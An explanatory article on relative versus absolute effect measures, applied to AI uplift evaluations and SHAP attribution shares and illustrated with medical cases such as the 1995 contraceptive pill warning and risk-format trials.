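# Relative and absolute measures of influence in AI model audits and dangerous capability reports

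## Relative and absolute measures, and when they disagree

A relative measure compares one quantity with another, as a ratio, a percentage change or a share of a total. An absolute measure gives a figure in the quantity's own units, such as a probability or a count, or the difference between two such figures. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 develops an illness without a drug and 2 in 10,000 develop it with the drug. The drug doubles the risk and adds one case for every 10,000 people who take it. A reader told only that the risk doubles cannot work out how many cases the drug adds. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* (Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues, 2022) notes that people tend to find the relative version more impressive.

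Reports on AI models often rely on relative figures. To explain a model's output, auditors compute attributions, which are scores for how much an input, a training example or an internal part of the model contributed to that output. They often publish these scores as percentages of the total. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have access to a model. The baseline is the performance of a control group, people who attempt the same task without the model. Evaluators may state uplift as a multiple of that baseline or as a difference from it. Medical statisticians have faced this choice for much longer, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

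### Definitions

Here p₀ is the probability of an outcome in the control group and p₁ is its probability in the treatment group, where the treatment may be a drug or access to an AI model. Statisticians call these probabilities risks even when the outcome is welcome. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) do so "for the sake of convention" in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook for reviewers at Cochrane, a medical evidence network. The table gives the standard measures, with their values for the drug above and for a second treatment that raises a probability from 40% to 80%.

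| Measure | Formula | From 0.01% to 0.02% | From 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 2 | 2 |
| Relative change | (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ | +100% | +100% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 2.0 | 6 |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 0.01 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / \|p₁ − p₀\| | 10,000 | 2.5 |

The risk difference and the number needed to treat are absolute measures, and the others are relative. The number needed to treat is the number of people who must receive the treatment to produce one additional outcome or prevent one. In an uplift trial, it would be the number of people who must be given the model for one more of them to succeed.

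Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a risk of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a risk of 0.95 means odds of 19. Risk and odds are nearly equal for rare events, but for common events the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, and readers often mistake one for the other. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a trial in which subsidies for rapid diagnostic tests raised the proportion of feverish people who got a malaria test from 51% to 73.8%. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. Misreading 2.7 as the risk ratio would imply that 138% of people got tested, which is impossible.

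Attribution reports use another relative measure, the share of influence. If a₁ to aₙ are the attributions of n components, the share of component i is |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. The formula uses absolute values because some components push an output up and others push it down, so their attributions would otherwise cancel in the total. Dividing a set of scores by a total, a maximum or some other reference to put them on a shared scale is called normalization.

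### Where the measures disagree

The two treatments in the table have the same risk ratio, yet one changes the outcome for one person in 10,000 and the other for two people in five. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) recomputes the results of real trials of blood-pressure drugs, which show a similar pattern. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 of its untreated level both in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk. In the moderate group, 200 in 1,000 would have had a stroke without treatment, so the drugs prevent 80 strokes per 1,000 patients, and doctors must treat 13 people to prevent one. In the mild group, 15 in 1,000 would have had a stroke, so the drugs prevent 6 per 1,000, and doctors must treat 167 people to prevent one. A drug with unpleasant side effects might therefore be worth taking in the moderate group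 but not in the mild group, even though the risk ratio is the same.

An absolute difference is also incomplete without its baseline. A rise of two percentage points may be from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%. Higgins and colleagues point out that the second rise is proportionally much larger and may matter more.

A ratio also has a ceiling on any bounded scale. No probability exceeds 1, so p₁/p₀ cannot exceed 1/p₀. If 66% of the control group has the outcome, the risk ratio cannot exceed about 1.5. The same applies to a test scored out of 100. If people average 50 points without a model, a perfect score with it gives a ratio of only 2. If they average 5 points without the model and 15 with it, the ratio is 3. The 10-point gain has a larger ratio than the 50-point gain, so a reader who compares the two tests by their ratios will rank them in the wrong order. The ceiling can also be used to check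 published figures. *The upper limits of risk ratios and recommendations for reporting risk ratios* advises researchers to report whether the confidence interval around a ratio reaches the upper limit.

At the other end of the scale, if nobody in the control group succeeds, p₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Statisticians usually handle this by adding one half to each of the four counts of successes and failures. Suppose that 0 of 20 people succeed without a model and 4 of 20 succeed with it. The corrected risk ratio is 9, but this depends heavily on the added halves. The risk difference is 20 percentage points and can be calculated without a correction.

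Counting failures instead of successes can greatly change a risk ratio. Suppose a model raises success on a task from 90% to 98%. The risk ratio for success is 1.09, which looks small, but failure falls from 10% to 2%, a fivefold drop. The risk difference is 8 points either way, with only the sign reversed, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, but the risk ratio has no such symmetry. There are "two risk ratios", as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) put it in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of the Cochrane handbook, and the choice between them can alter a review's conclusion.

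Whether the relative or the absolute measure is more useful depends on the use. A person who does the task once gains 8 percentage points in their chance of success. If a process has ten such steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success rises from 35% to 82%, assuming the steps are independent. For that process, the fivefold fall in failures is more informative than the 8-point difference.

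Shares of influence don't show how large the influence is. Suppose two models score loan applications out of 100. In one, three inputs have attributions of 8, 1 and 1 points; in the other, the same inputs have attributions of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01. The shares are 80%, 10% and 10% in both models, but the leading input moves an applicant's score by 8 points in the first and by less than a tenth of a point in the second, which would change hardly any decisions. Readers can recover this hundredfold difference only if the auditor also reports the total. This holds whether the attributions are Shapley values, which divide an output among its inputs by a rule from game theory, or come from another method. The shares still rank the inputs correctly, which is enough for some audits.

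### Expected harm

In a report on dangerous capabilities the outcome is somebody's success in doing damage. If people make N attempts, each with probability p of success, and each success causes damage D, the expected harm is N × p × D. A model that raises the probability from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else therefore adds

N × D × (p₁ − p₀).

The expression uses the difference between the probabilities, p₁ − p₀. Rewriting it with the risk ratio gives N × D × p₀ × (p₁/p₀ − 1), which still can't be calculated without p₀.

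Under the same formula, a small difference in probability can be a serious problem. If an attack would kill a million people, the rise from 0.01% to 0.02% adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. Doubling the success rate of a $1,000 fraud from 40% to 80% adds $400 in expected losses per attempt. An evaluator who dismissed the first change as a hundredth of a percentage point would mislead readers at least as badly as one who reported only a doubling. The trial measures the difference in probability, but the formula's other two factors have to come from other sources.

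The expression also assumes that the model does not change N or D. A model that makes an attack look easier may lead more people to try, and one that improves the weapon raises the damage. Uplift trials have a fixed number of participants, so they cannot detect the first effect.

### Jäntgen's case for absolute measures

The philosopher Ina Jäntgen generalizes this reasoning in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making*. The paper starts from the Heart Protection Study, a trial of the cholesterol drug simvastatin. The trial's investigators reported an 18% relative reduction in coronary deaths but not the risk difference, which was 1.2 percentage points. Jäntgen uses this example to ask which figure a patient needs.

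Jäntgen assumes that a rational person maximizes expected utility, that is, weighs the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Let u be the value of the desired outcome and u′ the value of going without it. Let a be the cost of the treatment, side effects included, and a′ the cost of what the control group received. The treatment is then the better choice exactly when

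p₁ − p₀ > (a − a′) / (u − u′).

The patient's own values and costs determine the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the risk difference, so anyone who knows it can decide. The risk ratio alone is not enough. Suppose the right-hand side is 0.1 and the risk ratio is 1.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the treatment adds 0.125 to the probability and the patient should take it. With a baseline of 0.3, it adds only 0.075 and the patient should refuse. Jan Sprenger and Jacob Stegenga made this part of the argument in 2017. Jäntgen notes that a ratio is enough when both options cost the same, because any improvement then settles the matter, though treatments seldom do cost the same.

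A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard faces the same kind of choice. If the safeguard would reduce p₁ back to p₀ at a cost of C, it is worth adding when N × D × (p₁ − p₀) exceeds C. Safeguards are rarely free, so the exception for equal costs will rarely apply.

Jäntgen then considers a choice between treatments from two different trials, a case that Sprenger and Stegenga had not separated out. The decision depends on the gap between the two treated probabilities. A chooser who knows both baselines can calculate this gap from either kind of measure, by adding each risk difference to its baseline or multiplying each baseline by its risk ratio. A chooser who knows nothing about the baselines can't calculate it from either. If the chooser knows only that the two trials had the same baseline, subtracting one risk difference from the other gives the gap, but the risk ratios aren't enough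 to calculate it. For example, suppose the risk ratios are 1.25 and 1.02, and the first treatment is chosen only if the gap exceeds 0.15. It is chosen if the shared baseline is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5.

A ratio never does better than a difference in these situations, and in some it does worse. Jäntgen concludes that researchers should always report absolute measures or the probabilities p₀ and p₁ themselves. The two-trial case applies directly to AI, where readers often compare one model's uplift with another's. If one trial recruited biology students and the other recruited people with no training, readers cannot meaningfully compare the two uplift figures, whether they are ratios or differences, until both sets of evaluators publish how their control groups performed.

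### Whether ratios carry over to other populations

Jäntgen's proof assumes that the frequencies in a trial match the probabilities the decision-maker faces. They usually don't, because patients differ from trial participants, and malicious actors from the volunteers in an uplift study. A measure is more useful if it stays constant as the baseline changes, but epidemiologists have long disagreed about which measure does.

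Standard practice in medicine favours ratios. The Cochrane handbook and the widely used GRADE guidelines tell clinicians to combine a patient's baseline risk with the relative risk from the trials, as *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) recounts. Deeks and colleagues cite empirical studies in which relative measures varied less from trial to trial, on average, than absolute ones. They advise reviewers to combine trials as ratios, then convert the result to a difference for a stated baseline, so that readers can weigh benefits against harms. The evidence for this practice is open to question, however. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk*, point out that statistical tests can be expected to reject constancy more often for risk differences than for odds ratios, so a count of rejections is weaker evidence than it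 seems.

A risk ratio can predict an impossible probability. For example, a ratio of 2 applied to a baseline of 60% gives 120%. Risk differences have the same problem, since a reduction of 10 points from a baseline of 7% gives −3%. Suhail Doi and colleagues have therefore argued for the odds ratio, which has no upper limit and always yields a possible probability. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats their claim that the odds ratio, unlike the risk ratio, is "portable" between populations.

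The odds ratio is awkward because it is non-collapsible, meaning that its value for a whole population need not be any kind of average of its values for the parts. Colnet and colleagues give an invented population in which a treatment changes the odds sixfold among women and sixfold among men, but only about fourfold in everyone together, without any bias in the data. A constant odds ratio is also always mathematically possible, but not necessarily likely.

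Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, defend a different answer, which the biostatistician Mindel Sheps published under the same title in 1958. They use the ordinary risk ratio when an intervention lowers a risk, but when it raises the risk they use the survival ratio, (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which compares the probabilities of escaping the outcome. Their argument is causal. A harmful drug can only make a difference to people who would otherwise have escaped the outcome, and it harms those among them who are susceptible to it. If that susceptibility is equally common in two populations and independent of the baseline risk, and if the drug never protects anyone, the survival ratio will be the same in both populations, whatever their baseline risks.

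Huitfeldt and colleagues use the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after the Pfizer vaccine against Covid-19. An Israeli study reported a risk ratio of 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a clinician applying that ratio would predict a risk of 3.2%, perhaps enough to advise against the vaccine. Applying the study's survival ratio of 0.999973 instead gives a risk of about 1.0027%. Huitfeldt and colleagues find the second prediction much more realistic, though they admit that their argument is theoretical and the constancy of the survival ratio still needs testing. For rare outcomes, the risk difference is almost exactly one minus the survival ratio, so it too should stay nearly constant. This supports an older rule of thumb in evidence-based medicine, "relative benefits and absolute harms".

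Colnet and colleagues view the risk difference more favorably. They prove that it is the only collapsible measure that can separate the effect of a treatment from the baseline both within subgroups and across a whole population. Applying an estimate of it to a new population then requires adjusting only for traits that alter the effect, not for everything that alters the baseline. But the result requires an effect that does not depend on the baseline, and they give a counterexample from Huitfeldt. Russian roulette kills one in six of the people who would otherwise live, so the survival ratio is five sixths whatever the baseline. If 1% of the players would have died of other causes in the following month, the game adds 16.5 percentage points to their risk of death, a risk ratio of 17.5. If 60% would have died anyway, it adds 6.7 points, a risk ratio of 1.1.

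Uplift raises the probability of an outcome, so it may well resemble roulette more than a blood-pressure drug. That comparison comes from work on medicine, and extending it to AI is an inference. Suppose a model rescues one in five attempts that would otherwise have failed. Novices with a 1% chance of success would rise to about 21%, and experts with a 50% chance would rise to 60%. Applying the novices' ratio of 21 to the experts would give an impossible probability of more than 100%. Applying the novices' difference of 20 points would overstate the experts' gain by a factor of two, which is a much smaller error.

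With other mechanisms, the ratio generalises better. For example, a project might need several independent stages to succeed, and a model might raise the probability of success at one of them from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of completing the whole project then rises by a factor of 1.8 for everyone, whatever their skill at the other stages, but the absolute difference depends on that skill. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how the model helps before choosing which measure to extrapolate from the trial to the real world.

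### When the absolute probabilities are unknown

The staged project also shows that a ratio can be useful when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. No trial can establish the chance that a given group would carry out a biological attack, but a trial can test one stage of the work. If the model does not affect the other stages, the ratio of 1.8 applies to the whole attack, whatever its probability was before. The trial's risk difference of 40 points has to be multiplied by the chance that the other stages all succeed. If that chance were 1%, the difference for the whole attack would be 0.4 points.

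Huitfeldt and colleagues raise a related objection to favouring differences on decision-theoretic grounds. They accept that a person who is neutral about risk needs only the risk difference. But to know the difference for a new patient, one must either know both probabilities, in which case the difference adds nothing, or have grounds other than convenience for thinking that the difference is constant across patients. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Jäntgen leaves open how well each measure extrapolates. Jäntgen's argument is about which figure a decision-maker ultimately needs, while the epidemiologists' argument is about which figure should be carried over from a trial.

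Anyone acting on a ratio needs an estimate of the baseline, even if it hasn't been measured. A ratio of 1.8 adds a thousand times more expected harm if the baseline is one in a thousand than if it is one in a million. An evaluator who cannot measure the baseline can at least state a range for it and calculate the expected harm at both ends.

Medical guidelines ask researchers to report both relative and absolute measures. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials, explains that relative measures are generally more stable across baselines but, when reported alone, lead readers to overinterpret effects on rare outcomes. But according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews of published trials have found that only 8% to 20% report both, and that the absolute measure is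 missing much more often than the relative one.

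## The 1995 contraceptive pill warning and trials of how people read risk figures

A British warning about contraceptive pills is a much-cited case of a missing absolute measure. On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on drug risks, announced that "third-generation" pills, which contain the hormones desogestrel or gestodene, carried twice the risk of venous thromboembolism (a blood clot in a vein, which can be fatal) that older pills did. According to *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009), about 1 in 7,000 women in the studies behind the warning had a clot on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The risk ratio was 2 and the risk difference about 0.014 percentage points.

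Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gerd Gigerenzer report in *Risk Communication*, an encyclopedia entry, that the warning reached family doctors, pharmacists and public health directors through 190,000 letters, and that the media received it too. Officials advised women to finish their course of pills and see a doctor, but thousands simply stopped taking them. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year, and argues that the absolute risk figure would not have caused such a panic.

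### What followed the warning

Estimates of the number of extra abortions vary. Dobson (1996), in *Why do we have to turn a scare into a crisis?*, put it at 3,000 six months after the warning. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, reported an official study that found 10,000 more abortions and 30,000 more conceptions than expected. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give 13,600 extra abortions and 26,000 extra conceptions. Each estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the warning, and the number of abortions had been falling until then.

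According to Laurance, the abortion rate among women aged 15 to 44 rose from 14.5 per 1,000 in the month of the warning to 16 per 1,000 by the following June, a relative rise of about 10% and an absolute rise of 1.5 per 1,000. The extra risk of a clot on the newer pills was about 0.14 per 1,000, so the absolute rise in abortions was about ten times larger, even though only some of the women in the abortion figures had ever taken those pills.

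Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the warning's effect from monthly records of conceptions, abortions and births. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in an outcome at a known cut-off, here the date of the warning. Women who conceived soon after that date could have acted on the news, unlike those who were already pregnant, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, a sudden change between them was the warning's effect. In the five months after the warning, conception rates rose by more than 7%, abortion rates by more than 9% and birth rates by 6–7%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and women of lower socioeconomic status. Standard methods applied to the same records understated some of these effects by up to 30–40% and missed others entirely.

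The published costs are less reliable. Gigerenzer's editorial puts the cost to the National Health Service at £4–6 million, but the entry with Gaissmaier gives £46 million for abortions alone, as does the New Statesman (2016), which adds £21 million for maternity care. These figures work out to about £3,400 for each of the 13,600 abortions and £1,700 for each of the roughly 12,400 additional births. An abortion is unlikely to cost twice as much as a birth, so the £46 million is probably "£4–6 million" with the dash missing.

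### Disputes about the baseline and the doubling

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer state the clot risk as a rise from 3 to 6 in 20,000, close to Gigerenzer's 1 to 2 in 7,000. Later figures are much higher. The table compares Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's figures with the European Medicines Agency's, from *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*.

| Group | Clots per 10,000 women, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer | Clots per 10,000 women a year, European Medicines Agency |
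|---|---|---|
| Not taking the pill | 1 | 2 |
| Older pills | 1.5 | 5–7 |
| Third-generation pills | 3 | 9–12 |
| Pregnant | 6 | – |

At the midpoints of the agency's ranges, the newer pills add about 4.5 clots per 10,000 women, three times the difference that Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer give. The risk ratio is about 1.75, close to the original 2, so the doubling has held up better than the "1 in 7,000" that critics of the warning offered in its place. *Risk of venous thromboembolism from use of oral contraceptives* gives 2,000 as the number of women who would have to switch to an older pill to prevent one clot, compared with the 7,000 implied by the 1995 figures.

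Most of the evidence reviewed here supports a real increase in the risk of blood clots on the newer pills compared with older ones, though its exact size is still uncertain. Del Bono and colleagues overstate the case when they write, citing a study from 2000, that new evidence "later disproved" the doubling. By the end of 1998, three major studies without industry funding had found a higher risk and three with industry funding had not, according to *A Tale as Old as Time* (2026). *Different combined oral contraceptives and the risk of venous thrombosis*, a 2013 analysis that pooled 26 studies, put the risk on the newer pills about 50–80% above the risk on pills containing levonorgestrel, an older hormone. The study that calculated the figure of 2,000 women found ratios of 2.1 and 2.2.

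### Which figure women needed in 1995

A woman choosing between an older and a newer pill that suited her equally well needed to know only which was safer. Jäntgen makes an exception for such cases, where the options cost the same and a ratio is enough. A woman considering stopping the pill needed the absolute risks, including the risk in pregnancy, which was twice that on the newer pills.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the warning's effect on clots. If all 26,000 additional pregnancies were among women who had stopped taking the newer pills, the pregnancies would have led to about 16 clots, compared with about 8 if the women had stayed on those pills. To offset the 8 extra clots, about 52,000 other women would have had to switch from the newer pills to the older ones. If many more than that switched, the warning reduced the number of clots, and its main harm was unwanted pregnancy.

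We can't tell from one event whether the absolute figure would have prevented the panic, as Gigerenzer believes. Other things went wrong too. Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, note that the regulator issued the warning before the scientific papers were out, and that many doctors received their letter only after the media reports. Del Bono and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole episode, including its timing and the press coverage. Isolating the effect of the wording requires an experiment that varies only the format.

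### Persuasion

Such experiments measure up to three outcomes: whether people understand the size of an effect, whether they accept or recommend the treatment, and whether their choices fit their values. The evidence is strongest on whether people accept or recommend the treatment.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2008), in *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, ran a pilot trial online with 770 people. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, at $50 a month and one pill a day. Without the drug, their risk of heart disease over ten years was 6%, and the drug would cut it by 30%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six descriptions of this effect. One was the relative reduction. The others were absolute:

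- the risk difference
- the number needed to treat
- the percentages who get heart disease with and without the drug
- the number of tablets needed to prevent one case
- "natural frequencies", which are counts of people in whole numbers

In the group that saw the relative reduction, 86% chose the statin, compared with 60–69% in the other five groups. The same team then ran the full trial with 2,978 people. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports that 74% of the relative-reduction group chose the statin, compared with 51–56% in the other groups. The full trial fell short of its recruitment target, but with about 500 people in each group, a gap of about 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. Results for the five absolute formats hardly differed from one another.

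*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, from Cochrane, summarizes a 2011 review by Elie Akl and colleagues that agrees with this. The review covered 35 studies from a search that ended in October 2007, before either statin trial was published. People found relative reductions more persuasive than risk differences, by a standardized mean difference of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), and more persuasive than the number needed to treat, by 0.65. Health professionals and the public responded alike. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. It is itself a normalized figure and doesn't show how many people would change their minds. The 20 points in the statin trial are easier to interpret, though they come from a single scenario.

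Absolute figures can be slanted as well. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, a 2013 study of general practitioners, asked some of them whether they would take medication to halve their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, and 68% said yes. It asked others whether they would take medication to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect, and 18% said yes. But the second question replaced the relative figure with absolute ones and also replaced the risk of dying with the chance of survival, so the 50-point gap can't be attributed to the relative figure alone.

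Not every study finds that relative figures persuade more. Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, found that about 60% of people accepted a drug described by its relative risk reduction, while about 80% had accepted a similar drug in an earlier survey that used the number needed to treat. But these were separate surveys with slightly different scenarios.

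### Understanding

Relative figures are more persuasive, but it is much less clear whether they are harder to understand. In Cochrane's summary, the standardized difference in understanding between relative reductions and risk differences was only 0.02. The confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.43, so either format could still have a moderate advantage. People understood the number needed to treat, also an absolute measure, less well than either.

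Experts misread these figures too. Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what a 25% reduction in breast cancer deaths from mammography screening means. Most of that third thought that screening would save 250 women in every 1,000, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, tested whether absolute numbers prevent this mistake. The trial took place in 2016 with 101 dentists on postgraduate courses in Rio de Janeiro. In its invented scenario, 4 in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth if untreated, 3 in 100 with treatment, and 2 in 100 with treatment plus antibiotics. One group of dentists saw these counts, while the other saw the 4% baseline and relative reductions of 25% and 50%. The researchers then asked how many patients in 100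 would avoid losing several teeth because of each treatment, for which the right answers are 1 and 2.

Among dentists who saw counts, 31% answered both questions correctly, compared with 25% of those who saw relative reductions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the antibiotics question alone, 50% of those who saw counts answered correctly, compared with 29% of those who saw relative reductions. Dentists who saw relative reductions often answered 25 and 50, as if the percentages applied to all patients and not just to the 4 at risk. Dentists who saw counts often answered 97 and 98, counting every patient who kept their teeth as helped by the treatment, although 96 would have kept them anyway. Overestimates of 20 patients or more were more common with relative reductions (69%) than with counts (45%).

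The counts in this trial gave the result under each treatment, so the dentists had to subtract to find the difference. Many didn't, and stating the difference as well might have helped. The dentists' other ratings don't clearly support either format. Those who saw counts rated the treatments as more effective, contrary to the usual finding. Their willingness to recommend antibiotics averaged 6.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 among those who saw relative reductions, but the trial was small and this gap was not statistically significant.

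Sorensen and colleagues tested understanding less directly by checking whether people respond to the size of a relative reduction. Interviewers asked 1,519 Danes aged 40 or over to imagine that they had a slightly raised risk of heart attack and that a daily pill would lower it. The pill had mild side effects and cost about £45 a year. The interviewers randomly assigned each participant a stated risk reduction of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60%. They also told about half the participants the baseline, which was that 10 in 1,000 patients like them would die of a heart attack within three years. The second column below assumes that the pill reduces deaths in the same proportion as heart attacks.

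| Relative reduction | Deaths prevented per 1,000 | Accepted, with baseline | Accepted, without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 2 | 56% | 66% |
| 30% | 3 | 54% | 62% |
| 40% | 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 50% | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 60% | 6 | 64% | 57% |

Among people who knew the baseline, a sixfold increase in benefit raised acceptance by only 14 percentage points, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when Sorensen and colleagues left out the 10% group. Acceptance showed no significant trend among people who did not know the baseline. Overall acceptance was almost the same with the baseline (57%) as without it (58%). Most participants (76%) said the size of the effect was not difficult to understand, and they said so equally often whether or not they had the information needed to calculate it.

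Adding a baseline to a relative figure does not seem to lead people to multiply the two. The survey is weaker evidence on whether absolute figures would have worked better, because no group saw the risk difference. Everyone was also told that their risk was "slightly increased", which may have conveyed much the same as 10 in 1,000.

### Choices that fit a person's values

If people who would benefit from statins tend to refuse them, a more persuasive format could improve their decisions. Carling and colleagues therefore tried to measure whether people's choices matched what they cared about. Before showing any figures on the drug's effect, they asked participants to rate how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay $50 a month and to take a pill every day, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They subtracted the ratings for cost and pills from the rating for heart disease to give each person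 a score, with a higher score meaning more reason to take the drug.

In the full trial, people with higher scores chose the statin more often in all six groups. The relative figure raised acceptance by about the same amount whatever the person's score. The statistical model predicted that, at the lower quartile of scores, 66% of people would accept the statin with the relative figure and 46% with the absolute figures. At the upper quartile, the predictions were 84% and 63%. Carling and colleagues conclude that the relative figure persuades people regardless of their values.

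The trial cannot show which group chose better, because the scores rank people by how much reason they have to take the drug but don't mark the score above which taking it is the right choice. Some people may have refused a drug that was worth taking for them because they saw an absolute format, or accepted one that wasn't because they saw the relative format. Choices followed the scores at least as closely in the relative group as in the others. Both trials also drew unusually well-educated volunteers. In the full trial, 63% had at least 17 years of education.

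Akl and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether relative figures help people choose in line with their values. None of the studies in their review measured actual behaviour, and none involved policymakers. A later, broader survey, *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (2023), lists 78 strategies for communicating health evidence and still cites Akl's review on numerical formats. The pill warning remains a rare case with data on real decisions, but it had no comparison group that received the absolute figure.

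### The CONSORT rule

The argument against reporting relative figures alone therefore rests more on arithmetic than on these trials. Patients have to weigh benefits against harms, and they can't do that if the two are on different scales. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) calls one version of this problem "mismatched reporting". In its example, an American task force reported that a bowel examination reduced the risk of death by 59% but perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 cases. Giving the benefit as a relative figure and the harm as an absolute one makes the benefit look larger and the harm smaller. The paper cites research that found such mismatches in about half of cancer screening guidelines.

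Item 26 of the main CONSORT checklist calls for "presentation of both absolute and relative effect size" for binary outcomes, meaning those with only two possible results, such as having a clot or not. It also calls for the number of participants in the analysis, the precision of the estimated effect, and the result in each group, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues published this edition of the checklist, the first full update since 2010, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* in April 2025.

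The separate item on harms requires only a list of all harms or unintended events in each group. A trial report could therefore follow the checklist and still give benefits as a percentage reduction and harms only as counts, as long as it also gave the absolute benefit somewhere. The guideline covers reports of randomized trials, so it would not have applied to the observational studies behind the 1995 warning or to the committee's letter.

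## Feature attribution reports that give each input a percentage share

Audits of AI models have no established counterpart to the CONSORT checklist, and many explain a model using only relative figures. A report on a credit model might attribute 40% of the influence on the model's predictions to income, 30% to existing debt and 30% to postcode. These percentages are often calculated from Shapley values, which are in the same units as the model's output, but the last step, converting them to percentages, removes the units.

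### How Shapley values become percentages

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, applies the rule to a model's prediction, with the model's inputs (usually known as features) as the members. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the value for feature i as

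φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights these changes so that the sum is their average over every order in which the features could be added.

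A model cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP fills them in from a background dataset, typically a sample of the training data. To find v for an applicant's income alone, the software keeps that income, takes the other features from each background applicant in turn, and averages the resulting predictions.

Suppose a model has two features, income and postcode, and gives an applicant a 75% chance of approval. Its average output over the background data is 50%. With only the income known, the average output is 60%, and with only the postcode known, it is 55%. Income adds 10 points if it is revealed first and 20 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 15 points. Postcode adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10 points. The two values add up to 25 points because Shapley values always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

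An exact calculation for a model with d features needs 2^(d−1) sets per feature, or 2,048 sets when d is 12, so most tools estimate the values from a random sample of sets. But for models built from decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate the values exactly and quickly.

To rank features over a whole dataset rather than for one prediction, tools average the absolute value of each feature's score across all the people in the dataset. Dividing each feature's average by the sum of all the averages gives its share of influence. Some papers, such as *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026), divide by the largest score instead, so the top feature gets 1.0. A score of 0.3 on that scale means 30% of the top feature's influence, which may be much less than 30% of the total.

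Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had a percentage score for each feature long before SHAP. This "relative influence" score adds up how much each feature's splits reduced the model's error during training, and software usually scales the totals to sum to 100. The score measures how useful a feature was in fitting the training data, so even before scaling it does not show how far the feature moves any individual prediction. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) normalizes absolute SHAP values to compare them with a similar tree-based score that is already normalized.

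### Two credit models with the same share

Suppose two lenders each use a model that outputs a probability of approval. The table gives the mean absolute Shapley value of each feature, in percentage points.

| Feature | First model | Second model | Share in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 0.27 | 40% |
| Existing debt | 15 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Postcode | 15 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Total | 50 | 0.67 | 100% |

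As in the earlier loan-score example, equal shares hide very different effects. Suppose each lender approves everyone who scores above 60%. In the first model, if income and debt put an applicant at 70% and postcode takes off 15 points, the score falls to 55% and the lender refuses the loan. In the second model, postcode typically changes the decision only for applicants within a fraction of a point of the cut-off, and there may be none because the predictions hardly vary.

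The comparison changes if each lender approves the top half of its applicants, whatever their scores. Each figure in the second column is the one in the first divided by 75. If the same is true of each applicant's attributions, the two models rank applicants in the same order and approve the same people. Postcode then changes the outcome in as many cases under the second model as under the first, and reporting its influence as 0.2 points would wrongly suggest that it is harmless. An auditor therefore needs to know how the lender uses the output before deciding which figure to report.

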